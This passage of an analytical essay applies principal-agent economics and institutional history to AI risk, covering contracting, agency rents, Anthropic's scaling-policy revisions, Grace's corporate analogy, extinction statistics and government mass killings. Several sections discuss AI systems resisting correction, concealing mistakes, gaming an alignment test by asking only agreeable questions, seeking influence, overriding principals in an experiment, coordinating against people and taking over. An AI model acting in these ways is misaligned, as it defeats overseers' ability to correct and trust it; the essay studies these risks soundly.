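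Programmers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the next obstacle might be a laptop. A general penalty for disturbing anything would fail if the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients and there was no time to go around the obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need machines that can consult the norms and institutions around them, as the worker does. They don't think programmers could build in all of a community's norms in advance, because that would be as hard as writing a complete contract.

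Today's language models could give the robot the worker's knowledge of these norms, but not necessarily her reasons for following them. A court can fine the robot's owner, which gives the owner a reason to train it better, but the fine gives the robot itself no reason to behave differently if its only goal is to move boxes.

Some of the economists' remedies also work less well on machines. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weakening a self-driving car's reward for speed, so that it still makes room for other drivers. This is sensible, but the reward can't be replaced with a fixed salary, because a system that learns from rewards learns nothing from one that never changes. They say that selling the business to the agent would mean giving the machine the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down. They propose a partial version in which a system that labels photographs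 is also rewarded for the network's advertising revenue and penalised for bad publicity. Google might then have avoided the offence it caused when its software labelled black people as gorillas. But a system penalised for bad publicity gains as much from concealing a mistake as from not making it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also make more speculative suggestions about AI that resists correction. When a contract turns out badly, the principal often has to pay the agent to accept a new one, and people might similarly have to compensate a powerful AI for giving up a wrong goal. Or people could look for misalignment by watching how willingly the AI asks for human decisions, since a badly aligned system loses more when it is overruled. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that a clever system could pass this test by asking only about questions on which it already agreed with people.

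They also draw on economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (the ability to get one's way in practice). A minister who signs whatever his officials put in front of him has only formal authority. People who used a superintelligence could easily end up in the same position, because they might not know when to use their undisputed right to overrule it.

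### Would a cleverer agent ruin its principal?

Economists have studied agents for decades, and few of their models predict disaster. This became part of a debate about AI in 2019, after the researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like*. Christiano expects something like Sears on a much larger scale, rather than a sudden takeover by a malicious machine. He argues that trial and error is very good at achieving goals that people can measure quickly, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice, but much worse at helping Bob work out whether he should. As machine learning widens this gap, he predicts, companies will profit by manipulating their customers, and police forces will reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security.

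Christiano also expects some systems to seek influence, because those that do will tend to spread. They would behave well as long as that helped them. Eventually, so many automated systems might fail at once that people could not recover.

Hanson (2019), an economist, replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this does not fit what economists know about agents. An agency rent is the extra that an agent can earn because the principal can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI doubles what people get, it may also double what they lose, but they still gain overall. Ruin would require far larger losses, and he knew of no support for that in a literature of some 234,000 papers. These papers usually assume perfectly rational agents and still find modest rents. He also doubts that a twelve-year-old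 monarch would be worse off choosing abler ministers.

Real child monarchs have had mixed luck. Louis XIV became king of France at the age of four. His chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, made an enormous private fortune and left Louis a stronger kingdom. Edward V of England was twelve when his uncle Richard became his protector in 1483. Within three months Richard had made himself king, and Edward disappeared in the Tower of London. Mazarin was at least as able as Richard, but an Italian cardinal could not become king of France, so he had more to gain by serving the king.

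Stuart Armstrong argues in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that agents betray their principals when they can get away with it. He concludes that Hanson has to assume institutions or rivals will be able to punish AI systems that abuse their power.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether his story required enormous rents. He said that it didn't, and that AI systems would earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence. If an employee spends his wages on a gun and shoots his employer, the murder is not an agency rent, and no model of his contract would predict it.

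Small rents can matter a great deal if their owners save them. Suppose AI systems control 1 percent of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows 3 percentage points a year faster than everybody else's. They will control half of the world's wealth after about 150 years, or after about 15 if the gap is 30 points. People could be getting richer the whole time. But one of Carlier and Davidson's readers pointed out that competition between agents ought to reduce their rents, perhaps to nothing. AIs are easy to copy, so competition might be fierce.

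Carlier and Davidson also considered sudden accidents, such as Stuart Russell's example of a machine asked to make the oceans less acidic, which succeeds but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Most economic models rule this out by assuming that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, and their results depend heavily on details. They very rarely include an agent who is cleverer than the principal. Carlier and Davidson searched at length and asked several economists, but found only two papers that did.

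Hanson objected in the comments that people can complain about unrealistic assumptions in any theory. Real employers are often unaware of what their employees can do, he said, so economists would have had good reason to model this if it explained much. Carlier and Davidson answered that the economists they had asked saw little point in such a model, because its conclusion, a disaster, follows almost immediately from the assumption that the agent has a disastrous option the principal doesn't know about.

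Hanson is right that the literature gives no reason to think smarter agents are worse in general. But most of these models assume that the principal is perfectly rational too, so an agent's intelligence gives it no advantage. The models are therefore of little use for predicting what happens when one side is smarter than the other. Hanson himself lists hidden actions and easy coordination between agents among the things that make agents harder to manage, and many copies of one AI might be able to hide their actions and coordinate easily.

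Carlier and Davidson offer some reassurance about enforcement by arguing that people would stop using AI systems they found they couldn't hold to their contracts. This applies to a system that cheats early and often, but not to one that waits until people can no longer stop using it.

Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models. A comment under Hanson's post describes an early experiment by Phelps and Ranson, *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' wishes in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, should be treated as an ordinary agency problem, including when one model delegates work to another. According to the paper, terms such as "deferred subversion" only rename familiar concepts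 from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested people. That may save AI researchers some work, but mechanism design relies mostly on rewards and penalties, which affect only an agent that wants something the principal controls.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sometimes the more powerful party breaks the agreement. In 1672 Charles II of England stopped payments on much of his debt, and his bankers could do very little about it. A king who can do this has to pay higher interest. If lenders want to earn 5 percent on average and think there is one chance in ten of losing everything, they have to charge nearly 17 percent. If the chance is one in fifty, about 7 percent is enough. The king would be better off if he could give up his power to default, but simply promising not to use it won't persuade anyone.

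Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that England solved this problem after the revolution of 1688. Parliament gained control over taxes and spending, and a king who broke his word to lenders now risked losing his income or his throne. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term government loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to about 3 percent in the 1730s. Historians dispute how much of this the constitution explains. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found in 2006 that British borrowing costs stayed high for some forty years after the revolution. But the theory itself is hard to dispute. It holds that a promise is credible when whoever made it would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

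AI companies have also made promises that nobody else can enforce. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic dropped this pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February.

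Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

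Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another of the company's reasons. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Sears had a similar problem because the people who judged whether a car needed repairs earned more if they said yes.

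Some conditional promises remain. Anthropic says it will delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also says it will delay if it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. These promises depend heavily on what others do. If every company promised to be careful only if all the others were, they could all be reckless without breaking their promises. To prevent this, some company has to be careful first, or someone outside has to make them all be careful together.

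In return for the weaker pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, kept both.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He admits that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to the mast, as Ulysses did. One critic in the LessWrong discussion said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He argued that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Another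 critic said that people had chosen careers because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for letting people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they still prefer the new policy to a pledge the company would not have kept. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the extra reports. They also think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if competition is the problem.

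North and Weingast's theory supports that last point. Charles II's lenders could refuse him another loan. The public had the most to lose from Anthropic's change, but it had lent the company nothing and so had nothing to withhold. Employees could resign and customers could leave, but either would have helped competitors that had promised less. Anthropic says it would probably be best for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. Such bodies could hold AI companies to their promises, roughly as Parliament did with the Crown, if governments gave them enough power to punish the companies.

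A superintelligence that promised to leave people in charge might keep its word because it wanted to, or because other superintelligences would refuse to deal with a known cheat. Otherwise it would have less to lose by breaking its promise than Charles II had by defaulting on his debts, since he needed to borrow again.

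## The argument that corporations and states have not destroyed humanity

According to the track-record argument, powerful institutions with imperfectly aligned goals have not destroyed humanity, so a misaligned AI need not destroy it either. Humanity has survived the broken promises of kings and companies. Charles II's default, for example, ruined several of his bankers but did not threaten anyone's survival.

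### Grace's corporate rewrite

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument for existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning the risk of extinction or something about as bad. It has three premises:

1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, because such systems are useful and because training may produce them by accident.
2. Their goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave the future about as worthless as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify a good goal or make a system adopt it, and a bad goal such as maximising a company's revenue can seem useful for a while.
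3. Systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining more money and power than people have.

She then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Goal-directed corporations make more money than aimless ones, but nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goal. A large corporation can also do things no individual can, so it gains resources more easily. By the same reasoning, corporations will very likely ruin the future. A few details don't carry over, such as the references to machine learning, but she doesn't think the argument needs them.

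Most people accept that corporations cause problems but don't expect them to end the world. If the premises are roughly true of corporations and the conclusion is false, the argument is missing something, both for corporations and for AI. This doesn't show that AI is safe, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doubts that it is overwhelmingly likely.

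She suggests several things the argument might have left out. Corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in to some extent. They may not be smart enough, or not coherent enough, to take over. She accepts that any of these could be the explanation, but anyone who relies on one has to add it to the argument about AI, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

If corporations are harmless because they lack coherence, the argument is harder to establish, because its first premise must be that AI systems will be more coherent than General Motors. That is a stronger claim than that they will have goals. Grace thinks many useful systems might not be that coherent. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for new ways to do so or try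 to become more single-minded. Customers might prefer such robots, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules.

If corporations are harmless because they aren't smart enough, then showing that AI will surpass the best individual human gives little reason to fear it. Grace means only this by "superhuman", and Boeing already surpasses every individual at designing airliners. A superintelligence, as defined earlier, would also far exceed people at tasks that a company can't divide among its staff. Her rewrite is therefore a better objection to fears about slightly superhuman AI than to fears about superintelligence.

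Grace also doubts that intelligence is what makes people powerful. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob is better off because he inherits other people's discoveries and can trade with millions of them. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. A single AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would probably not outdo a whole society. But she guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at working together, in which case they would gain the advantages Bob has over Alice.

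It also matters whether corporations would be dangerous if they lacked just one of these restraints. If any one restraint is enough to keep a corporation harmless, an AI would have to escape all of them to become dangerous. But if corporations are harmless only because the restraints work together, an AI that escaped one could be dangerous. The history of corporations can't settle this, because every large corporation so far has consisted of people, had limited intelligence and struggled to act as a single agent.

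### Can a corporation outgrow humanity?

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, change the argument instead of defending Grace's version of it. They argue that people will keep building more capable systems until some can overpower humanity, and they leave aside whether a somewhat superhuman AI could. People want things that are very hard to achieve, such as preventing all diseases, and competition makes easier goals harder. Once one party uses AI to win elections, for example, the other needs an AI that can beat it.

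They think corporations are different because no corporation has a clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A corporation employs relatively few people, who have different aims and find it hard to coordinate.

An organisation's small share of the world's population limits its power less than it might seem. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one person in 4,000. But a small organisation can grow by recruiting. Francisco Pizarro began the conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, and tens of thousands of local allies later joined him. Some states are also large already, and China contains about a sixth of humanity.

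Coordination is a more serious limit. If each of ten layers of management carried out 90 percent of what the layer above wanted, only about 35 percent of the chief executive's intentions would reach the bottom. Adding staff usually means adding layers, so a corporation that tried to grow large enough to overpower everyone else would get steadily worse at doing what its leaders wanted.

Jenner and Treutlein therefore concede Grace's point and supply the premise she asked for, which her version of the argument lacked. They say that AI can keep gaining ability until it surpasses all of humanity, whereas organisations of people can't. The argument now depends on a forecast that the history of corporations can neither confirm nor refute. They assume that such AI is technically possible. They also have to explain why people would build it before they could align it, since few people would knowingly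 use a system that was going to ruin them. They suggest that people might not notice the harm, or that methods that had worked on weaker systems might suddenly fail.

Jenner and Treutlein leave open when AI will become dangerous. One reader thought Grace had given good reasons to expect things to go well if AI improves slowly, and that Jenner and Treutlein had refuted a different claim, that AI will never become dangerous. They replied that they had not read her as arguing about slow progress. The difference matters because, with several decades, people can test safeguards and replace the ones that fail.

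In a footnote, they add that economic competition could itself lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, though much more slowly than AI gains abilities. Here they come close to accepting the conclusion about corporations that Grace expected readers to find absurd.

### Would AI systems work within the market?

Corporations mostly get what they want by selling things, and another reader of Jenner and Treutlein's reply asked why AI systems wouldn't do the same. People currently own almost everything, so an AI that wanted resources might do best by working for them. The reader accepted that a sufficiently capable AI could conquer the world as it was in 2022. But by the time anyone builds one, people should be better at controlling AI and may have other AI systems to help them.

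The reader compared AI systems to soldiers. Guns, cannons and missiles have made each soldier far more powerful than a man with a sword, but one soldier still can't conquer even a small city unless others join him. Someone who plans a coup has to rely on people who are breaking their own promises, and many coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate. If AI systems have the same difficulty, it isn't obvious that developers should train them to be cooperative, since this may also make them better at working together against people.

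Jenner and Treutlein had not addressed this well, as one of them admitted. He argued that if AI improves very quickly, it will outgrow society's institutions before they can adapt, so this hope depends on slower progress. Even with slower progress, AI systems might obey the law and leave people legally owning everything, while people found it increasingly hard to get what they wanted.

The reader thought this might be no worse than life today, because people are much better off than in the Stone Age even though clever marketing sometimes tricks them into buying bad products. The reply was that these benefits might not continue. Advertising may do little harm at its present strength, but superhuman persuasion could do permanent damage. Other AI systems might protect people from it, but neither the reader nor the respondent claimed to know whether they would succeed.

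Grace gives another reason to expect peaceful behaviour: taking over the universe takes far more resources than most goals require. She imagines AI systems that try to increase Amazon's market share within broadly legal limits. These systems might lead people to buy far too much from Amazon, but murdering everyone would never be the best way to increase its sales.

The strength of this argument depends on how much the AI values extra resources. Suppose it can either keep one guaranteed unit of resources or attempt a takeover that gives it 1,000 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If it values 1,000 units 1,000 times as much as one, it should attempt the takeover whenever its chance of success is above 0.1 percent. If the value it places on resources grows only with the square root of the amount, it should do so only when its chance is above about 3 percent. If it can use only a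 few units, it should hardly ever try. Most shareholders are closer to the last case, because a billionaire can't do much more for himself with a trillion dollars. The peaceful behavior of companies is therefore poor evidence about how a system that wants as much as it can get would act.

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the researcher Guive Assadi defends a more recent version of the market view, in which AI systems would own property. They would be extremely productive and willing to sell what they made to people, who would live off their land and their shares in companies.

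*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that owning capital would protect people for long. During the Industrial Revolution, landowners could have kept their position by selling land and investing in industrial firms. But most of the growth went to new companies, so someone who owned a share of every existing business would still have missed most of it. Many landowners stayed rich while their share of the country's wealth shrank. People who fear only extinction may find that acceptable, as long as those who overtake them keep respecting their property.

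### Governments and their rivals

Corporations may have behaved fairly well only because governments stopped them from behaving worse. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) repeated the demand to explain why human groups such as corporations are not an existential risk. One reader replied that some corporations obviously could be if nobody kept them in check.

Someone then asked the reader what keeps corporations in check and whether it would work on AI. The reader answered that monitoring, incentives and penalties keep them in check, but might work less well on AI. Governments already struggle to tax multinational companies, which have enough money at stake to pay teams of accountants to look for loopholes. A company with advanced AI could look much harder. The reader could not say exactly how an unchecked company would endanger everyone.

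The East India Company came closer to being unchecked than any other corporation in history. By 1803 it ruled much of India and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army by a common estimate. It acted like a state until a stronger one, Britain, forced it to stop. Parliament gradually brought it under control, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858, after a rebellion.

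This supports the earlier reply to Grace that states are a better comparison than corporations. That reply came from a contributor to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, who imagined a sister Earth where people have never formed a group larger than a family and ask us whether larger groups would be dangerous. Telling them only about corporations would be a mistake, because governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. Corporations might have done the same if governments had let them.

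Grace's argument works only if the conclusion about institutions is clearly false. That seems reasonable for Walmart, but many well-informed people think that states with nuclear weapons could end civilisation. The EA Forum contributor pointed out that no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever, though he thought new technology might plausibly change either. He didn't claim that states will end civilisation, and he concluded that their record might support the usual argument for AI risk or undermine it.

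One explanation for why no government has ruled everyone is that other governments won't allow it. A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* suggested that those who want only their own part of the world will unite against anyone who wants all of it, and that this arrangement may be stable. European history offers some support, since Napoleon's enemies formed one coalition after another until they defeated him in 1815.

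Chinese history is less reassuring, because the state of Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a time between 230 and 221 BC. Several of them had fought Qin together in earlier decades, but each had reasons to let its neighbours do the fighting, and by the end no coalition was strong enough to stop Qin.

Rivals also need time to react. If one of ten equally strong powers begins to grow 3 percent a year faster than the rest, it will take about 74 years to become as strong as the other nine together, which leaves them plenty of time to form an alliance. If it instead doubles in strength every year while they stand still, it will take just over three years. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer its rivals with them, but it had few bombs and a public tired of war.

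AI systems might also join forces instead of checking one another. In a recorded conversation about Grace's essay, a forecaster argued that poor coordination is the main reason not to fear corporations, and that AI systems with different goals could coordinate far better. For example, if one system's goal were to make everything red and another's were to make everything a cube, they could build a successor whose goal is to make red cubes and then shut themselves down.

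The other speaker doubted that two AI systems could easily merge into a successor. If both are neural networks that don't understand their own workings, neither can prove to the other what goals the successor will have, so they would face the same alignment problem that people do. The forecaster answered that they would at least know which training process had produced them and could repeat it. Companies can merge too, but the merger may not last. Daimler and Chrysler merged in 1998 and separated nine years later.

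Mutual checking has its own dangers. States with nuclear weapons deter one another by keeping those weapons ready to use, which prevents any of them from conquering the world but also makes an accidental war possible.

### What 300 years of survival can show

Suppose that for the last 300 years there has been a constant chance, p, that governments or corporations would wipe out humanity in any given year. The chance of surviving all 300 years is then (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Statisticians often set aside any value of p that would have given the actual record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value that remains is the solution of

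$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05$$

which is about 0.01, or 1 percent a year. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of years.) At 1 percent a year, the chance of extinction within a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Three centuries of survival can't rule that out.

This is the highest risk that fits the record reasonably well, not the most likely one, and a risk of zero fits even better. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula that can estimate the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 302 for the next year and about 25 percent for the next century. But the rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely at the start, which implies a 50 percent chance of extinction in the first year. Hardly anyone would start with that assumption, so 25 percent is probably too high.

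The answer also depends heavily on when the record begins.

| Record without extinction | Highest yearly risk that fits | Chance of extinction in a century at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| 81 years, since the first atomic bombs | 3.6% | 98% |
| 300 years | 1.0% | 63% |
| 5,000 years, since the early states | 0.06% | 6% |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 0.0015% | 0.15% |

Only the years in which institutions could have killed everyone should count as evidence. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everybody, across the wide range of environments that people live in. The pharaohs could not have killed the inhabitants of Australia, so their failure to do so is no evidence of restraint. This makes 1945 a better starting date than 1726, though even the first nuclear arsenals were far too small to kill everyone. Extinction is also such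 a high threshold that an institution could kill most of humanity and still count as not having destroyed it.

The longest record in the table is for natural risks. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used it in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to show that the yearly chance of extinction from causes such as asteroids and volcanoes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They warn that the record provides no similar limit for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear war. There is no record for superintelligence, so this method cannot set an upper limit on its risk.

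### Nobody observes an extinction

People can only look back on a history in which humanity survived. Suppose that on each of a thousand planets, institutions have a 1 percent chance per year of killing everyone there. After 300 years, about 50 of these planets still have people on them. Historians on all 50 can truthfully report three centuries without an extinction, but they would be wrong to take this as proof that their institutions are safe.

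*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* makes this point about the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The Earth's survival of similar natural events for billions of years doesn't show that they are safe, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had not survived. The paper instead uses the ages of planets. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

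Survival is still some evidence that the risk has been low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the selection effect by assuming that a species needs some time after it appears to develop the ability to study its own past. Suppose that this usually takes a million years but extinction usually comes within a thousand. The few species that develop the ability before going extinct will typically do so after about a thousand years, so they will look back on a short history. A species with a 200,000-year history can therefore still conclude that its risk has been low. In the simplest version of their model, the selection effect never raises the upper bound on extinction risk by more than a factor of about two.

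The exception is a model in which the ability to ask the question takes a fixed time to develop. If it always took 195,000 years, everyone who had it would have a history at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because evolution and culture involve a lot of chance.

People could already write history 300 years ago, so none of the years since were needed to produce someone who could ask about the risk from institutions. On this reasoning, the 1 percent bound needs no correction. Someone could still object that we had to be alive today to ask, however dangerous the last three centuries were. The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example is a good reply. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, the prisoner could not have observed any other result, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, our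 survival is evidence against very high risks, even though we could not have observed our own extinction.

### Near misses and smaller disasters

The selection effect is much weaker for events that most people survive. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) shows this with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a certain kind of catastrophe happens and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

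$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}$$

If half of all worlds suffer the catastrophe (P = 0.5) and one in ten of those survive it (Q = 0.1), 9 percent of surviving worlds will have it in their past, and their inhabitants will think it much rarer than it is. If nine in ten survive it, the figure is 47 percent, close to the true 50. If none survive it, the figure is zero.

Nearly everyone survives a false alarm about a nuclear attack, so people can count such alarms with little bias. Suppose there have been ten serious ones in the 81 years since 1945, and that each had a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war all ten times would have been about 60 percent. If a nuclear war had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from these alarms would be about 0.03 percent a year, or 3 percent a century. These percentages are invented, but experts can debate each one.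 The result is far below the 3.6 percent a year that survival since 1945 does not rule out, so near misses can be reassuring as well as alarming.

The frequency of smaller disasters can be used to make a rougher estimate. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson collected figures on wars from about 1820 to 1950 and found that each tenfold increase in deaths made wars roughly three times rarer. Only the two world wars killed around ten million people or more in that period, a rate of one every 65 years. If the pattern continued, a war that killed three billion people or more would happen about once in 1,000 years. But nobody knows whether the pattern holds for wars larger than any that have happened, and nuclear weapons may have changed it.

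Near misses also show what prevented the disaster. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. The year 1983 would simply add one to a count of peaceful years, but studying the incident lets us ask whether a machine in Petrov's place would have provided the same safeguard.

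## The harm that states and firms have done

The track-record argument rests only on humanity's survival. In the twentieth century, governments killed tens of millions of civilians and tobacco killed roughly 100 million people, without bringing the species anywhere near extinction. People reassured by humanity's survival still have to decide what those deaths imply about powerful institutions.

### Counting the dead

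The political scientist Rudolph Rummel used the term "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by agents of a government. The term covers deliberate famines and deaths in forced labour, but not the deaths of soldiers in battle. In *Death by Government* (1994), Rummel estimated that democide had killed about 169 million people since 1900, nearly 62 million of them in the Soviet Union.

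He later raised his total for the whole century to 262 million. *20th Century Democide*, a page on his website, attributes 50 million of the increase to colonial rule and 38 million to the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Together, these two additions make up a third of his final total. He had previously excluded the famine deaths, but added them after concluding that the government had caused the famine intentionally.

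Critics think Rummel's numbers are too high. The political scientist Barbara Harff complained in 1996 that he almost always chose figures close to the highest guesses. Dulić (2004), in *Tito’s Slaughterhouse*, compared his figures for communist Yugoslavia with demographic research and found them much too high, largely because he had relied on hearsay and biased authors. Rummel assumed that overestimates and underestimates would tend to cancel out, which works badly when the estimates are far apart. If a demographer estimates 100,000 deaths and an exiled politician estimates two million, the midpoint is just over a million, even if the demographer is right. Rummel rejected the criticism, and Dulić (2004), in *A Reply to Rummel*, answered that Rummel had avoided its main point, the quality of his sources.

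Harff became more sympathetic over time because few killers keep accurate records. For Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, she first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths, then lowered them after reading a CIA study that suggested 1.2 or 1.3 million. Cambodia had about 7 million people, so even the lowest figure means roughly one in six people died.

Butcher, Goldsmith and colleagues (2020), in *Introducing the Targeted Mass Killing Dataset*, cite a much lower worldwide estimate by Charles Anderton, that more than 84 million civilians had died in mass killings since 1900, while about 36 million combatants had died in wars. Rummel counted six victims of democide for every death in combat, and Anderton's figures imply a little over two.

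### The famine of the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China fast enough to overtake Britain within about fifteen years. Villagers had to join communes, which took over their land and fed them in common kitchens. Millions left the fields to build dams or smelt iron, and the largest famine in history followed.

Mao expected enormous harvests, and local officials competed with one another to report them, as Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), in *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, found. An official who reported an ordinary harvest looked lazy or disloyal beside a neighbour who claimed a record. The officials above him often added something of their own. According to EBSCO, the government reported 375 million tons of grain one year, when farmers had grown only about 200 million. Nobody had to tell an enormous lie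 to produce an error of that size. If a work brigade, commune, county, prefecture and province each add 13 percent, 200 million tons becomes nearly 370 million. (Some officials told enormous lies anyway.)

The state based its demands for grain on these reports. A third of 375 million tons is 125 million, which is more than 60 percent of 200 million. The state never managed to take that much, but according to official figures published later, it took about 40 percent of the 1959 harvest of 170 million tons. An official who could not fill his quota had to either admit that he had exaggerated or accuse the peasants of hiding food. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* describes officials beating to death people they suspected of hoarding grain.

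In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao dismissed him and purged officials who seemed to agree with him, so reporting a shortage became even more dangerous.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61* reports that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive, and that regions that produced more food per head had higher death rates. Inflexible quotas can explain this. Suppose planners expect one region to grow 300 kg of grain per person and another to grow 500. They want to leave 200 kg per person in each, so they demand 100 from the first and 300 from the second. If both harvests are 20 percent smaller than expected and the quotas don't change, the first region keeps 140 kg per person and the second keeps only 100.

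Historians disagree about how much Mao knew. Fan and colleagues conclude that the false reports kept the central government from recognising the famine and organising relief for two years. Frank Dikötter, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, says that Mao received many reports of what was happening and demanded more grain anyway. He quotes Mao telling a secret meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Anthony Garnaut has argued that Mao was talking about industrial projects, many of which he wanted to cut. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, also concludes from the archives that the campaign's failure was soon obvious and that officials deliberately ignored it.

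Both accounts could be partly right. A ruler who punishes people for bad news will still receive some, along with plenty of good news that he would rather believe.

The death toll is uncertain too. *Great Leap into Famine* (Ó Gráda, 2011) reports that specialist demographers' estimates range from 18 to 32.5 million. The Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng estimated about 35 million, and Dikötter at least 45 million. *Tombstone*, in the London Review of Books, calls Dikötter's figure 10 million higher than most experts' estimates but "not preposterous". Ó Gráda is harsher, saying that Dikötter took the highest of the demographers' figures and raised it further because archives recorded more deaths than local gazetteers.

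Estimates of the famine's death toll depend heavily on how many people would have died without it. China had about 650 million people, so raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate by 650,000 deaths a year, or 2.6 million over four years. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda thinks this is implausibly low, because the rate was probably about 25 just after the revolution of 1949. He points out that if the communists really had reduced it to 10 in less than a decade, they would have saved more than 30 million lives before the famine began.

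Ó Gráda also blames China's poverty. China was one of the poorest countries in the world in 1957 and had suffered terrible famines under earlier governments. The same policies would presumably have killed far fewer people in a country twice as rich.

### Which governments kill

*Democracy, Power, Genocide, and Mass Murder* (Rummel 1995) argues that a regime's unconstrained power best explains democide (murder by government), and that wealth, education and ethnic diversity do not account for it. *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat 2006) examines this using 163 episodes of mass killing between 1820 and 1998. It ranks countries in each decade by how openly they chose their leaders and how far they limited their leaders' power. The most democratic quarter accounted for 0.1 percent of the deaths. Five episodes in China, the Soviet Union and Germany, which do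 not include the Great Leap famine, accounted for 71 percent.

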